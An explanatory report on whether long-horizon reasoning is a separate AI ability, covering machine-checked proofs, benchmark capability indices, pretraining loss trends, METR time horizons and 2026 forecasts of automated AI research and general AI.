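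In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the 2008 Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that the startup's research system, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, had the proof by the third day.

People had a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified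 it the next day.

Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 also built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so a proof was already known to exist, but the model still had to make a very long argument exact enough for a computer to accept.

Some of these results are stronger evidence of sustained reasoning than others. A long run may consist of thousands of separate attempts, one of which has the right idea. The 3-SAT algorithm could have come from such a search, and three days of work by a research system might include many agents and abandoned approaches. The long Lean proofs are better evidence because later steps use earlier results. Together with the Fermat run, they show that AI systems can build on their own earlier work at a very large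 scale, at least in mathematics.

The search for high-rank elliptic curves shows that more computation doesn't always bring a new idea. An elliptic curve is a type of equation, and its rank is roughly the number of independent rational solutions it has. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, by Quanta Magazine (November 2026), reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Finding a curve of rank 33 would set another record but wouldn't settle the open question of whether ranks can grow without limit.

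### Why proofs and ordinary work can go differently

A proof checker makes long work much less fragile. Suppose a model writes 17 million lines with no checker and gets each one right with probability 99.9999%. The chance that all of them are right is about one in 24 million. With a checker, the model has to retry a wrong line, but later lines don't build on the error. The model can also start the next part of the proof from a result the checker has verified.

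OpenAI released a set of mathematics results on October 6, with formal versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others the same day. Readers caught or could check these errors because mathematics has strict rules for what counts as a proof. Epoch AI's pilot experiment had no such rules, so a plausible but wrong interpretation could survive to the final report.

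A proof also has an unusually clear goal. The conjecture states exactly what the model has to establish, and it doesn't change partway through. A model told to "design an informative experiment" has to decide for itself what would be informative, and it may work for hours toward something nobody wants.

However, a clear goal isn't always enough. In the video game Slay the Spire, the player builds a deck of cards over a long series of fights, and an early choice can make a later fight unwinnable. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of runs at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. The game has fixed rules and a clear win condition, but the player learns the result only at the end of a run and can't undo a bad choice. By contrast, a human or AI mathematician can abandon a failed lemma and lose only the time spent on it.

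This suggests that the timing of feedback matters as much as its accuracy. A model can repair mistakes early, when this takes less work, if a checker accepts or rejects each step, but from a verdict at the end it can learn only whether to start again. Much ordinary work is closer to the game, since a company may not learn that it chose the wrong design until it has built a product around it.

Missing context is another difference. Most of what a model needs to work on a famous conjecture is in published mathematics, which may have been in its training data. To change OpenAI's serving code, a model may need information such as why an engineer chose an odd setting two years ago, or which team will object to a new dependency. If nobody wrote this down, a better memory won't supply it. A colleague might, but the answer may then count as human help under OpenAI's measure of unaided success.

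Familiarity with the code also affects the comparison of time horizons. METR times people who are new to a project, while an estimate for an OpenAI researcher may assume someone who already knows the code. If a newcomer would take three times as long, the 2.2-hour horizon from OpenAI's October figures becomes 6.6 hours on METR's scale, and the gap with a 40-hour benchmark horizon falls from 18-fold to sixfold. If 30% of the delegated tasks were also impossible, the gap falls to a little over twofold. Both assumptions are guesses, but a large gap in the published numbers could come from a much smaller difference in what agents can do.

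A list of solved conjectures also leaves out the ones that AI systems tried and failed to solve, whereas OpenAI's 46% accounts for failed tasks. If a company ran its best model on 1,000 open problems and had a 1% chance of solving each, it could expect to solve about ten. Those would be real achievements, but they wouldn't mean that the next long run was likely to succeed.

A list of breakthroughs is therefore more like a peak score than a success rate. It is good evidence that a system can sometimes sustain difficult work, because selective reporting cannot make a false proof pass a sound checker. To show how reliably the system does this, companies would have to choose the problems in advance and report every run, including its length, its cost and each time a person stepped in.

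## Is the ability to use long runs separate from underlying capability?

To test whether long-horizon reasoning varies separately from a model's other abilities, researchers need more than a list of successful long runs. They need results from many models and a good measure of underlying capability. The two candidate measures are an index that combines many benchmarks and pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before any further training. In 2026, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster, while capability indices stayed on their old trend. One explanation is that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens.

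### How an index turns many benchmarks into one number

The ECI combines 41 benchmarks, and most models have taken only some of them. Epoch AI therefore estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark together. In Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a logistic curve connects them. In simplified form, it is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones.

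Suppose a is 1 for two tests, and model A scores 50% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. The hard test is then ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 1.39 units more difficult than the easy one. Model B takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so it is 1.39 units more capable than A and should score 80% on the easy test. With enough overlaps like this, the index can compare models released years apart that never took the same test. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

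The ECI gives each model only one capability number, so it assumes a single factor. A second ability would show up only as errors in the predicted scores, and Epoch AI finds that the predictions match the actual scores very well.

Critics object that the units of such an index don't represent equal amounts of ability. The index treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a test as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%, but only because it uses a logistic curve. IQ has the same problem, since going from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain as going from 115 to 130. Fithian found that time horizons have uneven units too. Uneven units matter little for rank correlations, which use only the order of the models, but much more for claims about the speed of progress, because stretching part of a scale can create or hide an acceleration.

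### How many factors do benchmark scores contain?

A model's rank on one benchmark helps predict its rank on others, which suggests that benchmarks measure related abilities. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category.

Researchers count the factors behind such correlations in two main ways. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that this method treats all variation as shared between benchmarks. Factor analysis attributes some of the variation to measurement error or to skill at one particular test.

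Most studies find one dominant factor. It accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and for 90% among 19 models on five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70%, but up to three are larger than random data would produce. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models cognitive tests like those psychologists give to people and found two dimensions, with the larger explaining only 39% of the variation. It found only one dimension when the analysis was limited to 12 key scores.

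The number of factors therefore depends on the tests and on the rule for deciding when a factor is real. Zhu points to a 2026 study that found eight factors under a looser rule than his own. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to test collections that cover too few kinds of ability. Psychologists took decades to assemble a broad enough set of tests for people, and AI may need a different set.

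Existing collections of benchmark scores are poorly suited to detecting a separate ability to use long runs. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* kept only each model's best result across reasoning settings, which removes the comparison between small and large token budgets. Zhu kept each setting as a separate entry, but if a model does better on everything when it reasons more, those entries strengthen the general factor instead of revealing a second one.

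Epoch AI's analysis did find a weak second component, just large enough that chance might not explain it. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as working in a simulated company or operating a desktop computer, but relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. Despite its link to agentic tasks, the component doesn't appear to measure endurance. One of its highest scorers was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which didn't reason before answering, while GPT-5, a reasoning model, was among the lowest. Longer runs also helped on hard mathematics in McFadyen and colleagues' tests, so an ability to use them should raise mathematics scores along with agentic ones. The analyst's colleague described the component as "it's Claude", and it probably reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

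Even if a single factor explained all the variation in benchmark scores, it would still be unclear whether a single ability caused it, because companies may be improving separate abilities at the same time. Epoch AI calls this a "contingent" world, as opposed to a "deep" one, where a single ability governs everything. The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in coding agents did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

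### Progress over time can imitate a single factor

Suppose two abilities are unrelated among models released in the same year, but the yearly averages of both rise together. If, for each ability, the standard deviation between yearly averages is twice the standard deviation within a year, the correlation across all models is 2² ÷ (2² + 1²), or 0.8.

Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. After he removed the date trend from every benchmark, that factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. A strong general factor remained, and the adjustment may remove too much, since the date trend includes real improvements in newer models.

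Combining benchmarks evidently helps to predict time horizons. Donahue found a close match between time horizons and the ECI, which combines benchmarks, whereas *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, used them one at a time and accounted for a median of 62% of the variation. But the same problem affects Donahue's match. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates correlations, and gives METR's time horizons as an example. A harder test would be whether the ECI still predicts which model has the longer horizon when all the models were released within a few months of one another.

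### Capability that pretraining loss misses

Pretraining loss is a useful contrast to an index because it measures a model before it has learned to reason at length or use tools. A base model, meaning one that has only had this initial training, reads text it has never seen and assigns a probability to each next token. Over N tokens, its log-perplexity is

−(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the actual next token)

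Du (2024) argued that loss is a better measure of what a model has learned than model size or the amount of training data, because different combinations of the two can use the same training compute but produce different losses.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that the industry's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. He published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models as a first step toward a shared measure of progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and the 0.76 model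 gave it about 47%.

Pachocki also notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, doesn't lower perplexity. Researchers can therefore use loss as a proxy for underlying capability without run-time compute, and ask how much capability varies among models with the same loss.

Models with similar pretraining losses can differ greatly in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The objection about unequal units doesn't apply to this comparison, because any formula for converting loss into capability would give two models with the same loss the same score.

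Anthropic had a similar experience. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) emphasizes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterward. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, his main finding is that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability, as measured by the ECI among other things, with almost no change in loss. The loss is stable partly because it describes the model before this training, so the informative result is how much capability the training added.

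In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of this effect for open-weight models. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then used a linear regression to predict ECI from loss and release date. The regression accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI.

At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points per year, 52% as fast as the 13.3 points per year for the best open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov got about the same result whether he measured loss on code, web text or other material. He is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, particularly if companies had to stop improving pretraining and put all their effort into other methods.

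These results show that something other than pretraining loss raises capability, but not that it is the ability to use more tokens. Reinforcement learning also teaches models to write code, solve science problems and be helpful, and some of those skills could improve even a one-line answer. In Ivanov's model, release date stands for everything that changed over time apart from loss, so the ability to use more tokens may account for only part of the 52%.

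One piece of evidence suggests that recent progress depends partly on how many attempts and tools models are allowed. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October, both at roughly the time reasoning models appeared. But Epoch AI found no acceleration in an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. If newer models owe much of their advantage to long cycles of trying and checking, we would expect them to gain least under these limits. Epoch AI also notes that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of setup, so the models may have had less relevant practice.

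### Why loss and capability diverged in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between four and ten.

The earlier decline was very uneven. The drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is about as large as the fitted line's decline from late 2022 to early 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

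Capability indices have no matching break in early 2026. METR checked the ECI and its own METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues used in the November update. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the ECI in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later. That 20-point gain is only slightly above the long-run trend of 16.6 points per year that Ivanov cites. A sevenfold speedup would have been obvious, but a modest one could be hard to see because the interval for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4 and Epoch AI has since adopted a new statistical method (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

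Techkoll summarizes a possible explanation that METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered on December 5. They propose that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use multiple output tokens. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes. Models can use tokens flexibly on both indices, so both would reflect such progress. On this view, while loss was flat, OpenAI's gains came mainly from better token use, and pretraining has contributed more since.

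This explains the earlier period well, but it explains the later one only if two changes happened to offset each other. Suppose an index rises by 16 points per year, 2 from lower loss and 14 from better use of tokens. If loss then falls seven times as fast, and each unit of reduction adds as many points as before, lower loss contributes 14 points per year. The index stays on trend only if the contribution from token use drops from 14 points to 2 at about the same time. A company might cause that drop by moving compute and researchers from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but there is no direct evidence that OpenAI did.

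The unequal units could make a coincidence unnecessary. If a point near 170 on the ECI represents more ability than a point near 130, underlying capability may have accelerated while the index kept rising at its usual rate. However, the unequal units can't explain why GPT-4o and o3 had such different scores. The case for something beyond loss is therefore much stronger than the case for this account of 2026.

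### Other explanations

The sudden fall in loss may be due to OpenAI catching up after a delay. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved its problems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After solving its pretraining problems, OpenAI could have applied its accumulated ideas and unused compute in quick succession. This would explain why loss fell when it did, but not why the indices stayed on trend, so it is compatible with METR's hypothesis.

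nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, looks at each company's ECI scores separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. He suggests that both speedups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. The record across all companies then followed OpenAI first and Anthropic afterward, so a change at one company need not bend the overall trend at the same date.

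If he is right, the timing supports a second source of capability, because OpenAI's speedup came while its pretraining loss was nearly flat. It also weakens the comparison between OpenAI's loss and the ECI record, which Anthropic held by November 2026. Comparing each company's loss with its own ECI scores would be fairer. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, Techkoll reports, but the change is less clear because the loss had already been declining. The two companies used different text, so their loss figures aren't comparable.

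Part of the pattern could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for GPT-4o's new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.91 per token on a text of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 900 longer tokens and the model predicts the text equally well, the total is still 910, but the average rises to 1.01. This could have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

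Ord has also raised a concern about the text OpenAI used to measure loss, which came from its own codebase. Recent models train more on code, so they may have improved more on that text than on other kinds. Ivanov's results make this less worrying, since his estimate hardly depended on the kind of text, but he tested only open-weight models.

### Equal loss, different token budgets

To separate token use from underlying capability, researchers could compare models that have equal pretraining loss but different later training, and test each at several token budgets. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how to test models at the low end of that range. It evaluates 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before they answer.

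Suppose models A and B have equal loss, but B has had more reinforcement learning. The table shows B's lead over A, in points, under four possible explanations. The figures are invented, and each run is continuous.

| What explains B's advantage | No reasoning tokens | 50,000 tokens | 5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because only loss matters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B is better at the tasks in general | 10 | 10 | 10 |
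| B uses tokens better at every length | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| B is better only at long runs | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 rules out the first row for that pair, but their ECI scores don't show which of the other three applies. METR's hypothesis predicts something like the third. B would probably have some general advantage as well, so researchers would look at how much its lead grows with the budget.

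Outsiders can't run this test on closed models because companies rarely publish losses and don't release the base models. But Ivanov has measured loss for 19 open-weight models, and anyone with enough compute could run those at several compute budgets. Few pairs would be usable, and open-weight models may gain less from very long runs than the best closed ones.

Only the fourth row would put long-horizon reasoning beyond benchmark scores, because it describes an ability that a benchmark with a tight token budget would miss. In the third row, B is already ahead on an ordinary benchmark with a 50,000-token budget, so the ability to use tokens would be separate from pretraining loss but not from benchmark scores. Similarly, o3's advantage over GPT-4o appears in the ECI but not in their losses. So far, no published comparison has matched models closely enough to find the ability described in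 the fourth row.

Answering the statistical question takes more than a few matched pairs. It also requires comparing many models released at about the same time. If their lower-budget scores predicted almost all of the differences in how much they gain from longer runs, the ability to use long runs would depend on the same factor as their other abilities. Large differences that those scores didn't predict, and that persisted in repeated runs, would be good evidence of a second factor, particularly if the models' horizon residuals differed too.

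## How does the answer change forecasts of general AI?

Until that comparison is available, forecasters who put a date on general AI have to assume something about tasks longer than any that researchers have tested well. They can simply extend today's trends if long-horizon reasoning improves along with everything else. But if it is a separate requirement, a trend measured on shorter or more easily checked tasks may give a date that is years too early.

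### From 12 hours to a working month

The simplest way to forecast general AI is to extend the growth in time horizons. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary, reports that METR's trend pointed to AI completing tasks that take experts a month between 2027 and 2031. A working month is about 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so reaching a month takes log₂(167 ÷ 12), or 3.8, doublings. That is about 14 months at METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or 27 months at the original seven.

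The table repeats the calculation from two later starting points. The 80% figure is for Claude Mythos Preview and comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | If doubling every 3.6 months | If doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50% success, February 2026 | 3.8 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
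| 40 hours at 50% success, November 2026 | 2.1 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, May 2026 | 5.8 | Early 2028 | Autumn 2029 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by about seven months on the fast trend and more than a year and a half on the slow one. Errors in the horizons matter less. The factor of 2.3 error that ErnestScribbler found possible equals 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date by four to eight months.

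These dates hold only if going from week-long to month-long tasks is no harder for models than going from day-long to week-long ones, and if the tasks resemble METR's. OpenAI's internal records imply a 2.2-hour horizon and suggest a doubling time of five months. At that rate, models would reach a horizon of one working month in about 31 months, in spring 2029.

### Does each doubling get easier?

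*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, assumed that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. This assumption has little effect on when a horizon of one working month arrives, but a large effect for one working year. Going from 12 hours to a working year (2,004 hours) takes 7.4 doublings, or 27 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the year-long horizon arrives in 20 months and an infinite one in 36 months. If each takes 10% more time, the year-long horizon arrives in 37 months.

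The AI Futures Project's later forecasting model has a setting for this. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) says that changing this setting alone can move the AI Futures model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. It argues that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the right value.

Cotra gives a reason to expect shorter doubling times. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long software project is easier to divide, and projects that take years of work nearly always have milestones and a team. If very long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size. Some agents would manage the work and others would do it, using good records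 in place of a shared memory.

She doubts this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. The argument also depends on agents succeeding consistently. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 4.7 doublings short of 80 hours, which agents would reach in autumn 2027 on the fast trend and early 2029 on the slow one.

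Kokotajlo's own dates depend on horizons growing at an increasing rate. The AI Futures model's main milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep even if that meant firing all its human software engineers. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and estimated that horizons were doubling every four months. The best 80% horizon at the time was about 1.5 hours. If it kept doubling every four months, it would reach one working year in autumn 2029, but his median date for the automated coder was mid-2028.

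### Forecasts based on the speed of research

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project no longer relied mainly on time horizons. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The project came to prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it.

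A simple version of the new method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The starting value is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's employees reported 4 in an April survey. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 adds nearly a year to the forecast.

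This method doesn't need a theory of endurance, because if engineers lose most of their time to long tasks that agents can't finish, current uplift already reflects that. But the extrapolation assumes that AI will take over the remaining work at the same rate, and one of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, considers it plausible that weak judgment or poor alignment will become the bottleneck.

METR's simpler model shows what such a bottleneck would do. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and doesn't use time horizons. If AI automates a share f of research tasks and does them very quickly, people can concentrate on the rest, and the speedup is

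1 ÷ (1 − f)

Automating half of research doubles its speed, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. In the model, the automated share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows, and the median simulation passes 99% in 2032. That date holds only if the last tasks are similar in kind to the earlier ones. If 20% of research needed sustained judgment that AI systems lacked, the speedup could never exceed fivefold, however much compute companies added.

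### The November 2026 update

Forecast dates for general AI moved again in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

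All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define it as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

These forecasts extrapolate from the speed of research, so they barely depend on the length of task a model can complete. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI must make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to double the overall pace of research, because research also depends on computing power and new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. By METR's formula, a tenfold gain would leave people with at most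 a tenth of the original work. If so, sustained judgment couldn't be much of a bottleneck in today's AI research, though it could still make up most of the remaining tenth.

The evidence for the acceleration is difficult to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of that material had several plausible interpretations. The main public measurement is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, whose uneven units could exaggerate the speedup. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then speed up until it reached superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow that progress.

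### If work without feedback is a separate bottleneck

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's suite, 50% horizons are about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks and a third to a half as long on tasks inside AI companies. Horizons on the two kinds of work therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or 5.3 to 5.9 doublings. If both improve at the same rate, company tasks reach a given horizon 19 to 21 months after easily checked ones, or more than three years after at the slower rate. Messiness and missing context contribute to this gap, as does weak feedback.

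The delay could be much longer if judgment improves at its own rate. Suppose models can now do four hours of work that has no reliable check, and that this horizon doubles once a year. They would then take 5.4 years, until 2032, to reach a working month of such work. Whether models could do month-long coding tasks by 2027 or 2028 would no longer matter much, because the slower ability would determine when general AI arrived.

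Some signs suggest that models' judgment is improving quickly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments. Yet Opus 5 scored near chance on the research proposals in TASTE. P-Zero's tasks had verifiable answers, so the two results are compatible if models have learned good judgment mainly where someone could check it. Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival of the superhuman researcher partly by extending recent growth in research taste, so their forecast date depends on that skill carrying over to questions nobody can check quickly.

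### Experts who expect general AI around 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

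Because of the condition, the headline dates make AGI sound closer than the experts' answers imply. Someone who gave the median expert's answers would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065.

The same panel expected much faster progress on time horizons. The median superforecaster thought models would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, 19 years before AGI. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow more than six-billionfold in those 19 years. The panel evidently doesn't equate AGI with the ability to complete longer software tasks.

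A forecast of general AI near 2050 can be right only if progress slows drastically or AI remains unable to do some kinds of professional work for decades after it can complete long coding tasks. That delay could plausibly arise because some work requires sustained judgment with little feedback, or because the definition is so broad that a system that fell short in a single occupation would not qualify.

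### How the forecasts have done

Short-term forecasts of time horizons have mostly been too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20, but she allowed for faster growth. By March she called her software forecasts "much too conservative". Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and she now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

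The November figure of about 40 hours is well above her first median but far below her revised guess. Going from 40 hours to 100 would take almost five months at the current rate, so her revised guess was probably too high.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also guessed low. The median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but before the survey closed, Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours.

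*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. A commenter on tdko's thread noted that its faster-than-exponential curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, a level that Mythos Preview hadn't quite reached in May 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised the figure to about 75%. The scenario was early by months, an error much smaller than the decades-long difference between its authors' forecasts and the expert panel's.

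Forecasters also predicted that growth in time horizons would slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of the total, a company can give it ten times as much compute and raise the total by only 9%. If it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. The easy gains should therefore run out, and several forecasters expected the doubling time to return to seven months during 2026 or 2027.

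That slowdown hasn't happened so far. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time for horizons in 2025 at about 135 days, and METR's latest estimate is about 110 days. The argument may still be right about reinforcement learning if something else has made up the difference, such as the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss or AI's contribution to research. If growth slowed to the old rate now, a 40-hour horizon would reach a working month in early 2028 instead of mid-2027, and a working year in early 2030 instead of mid-2028.
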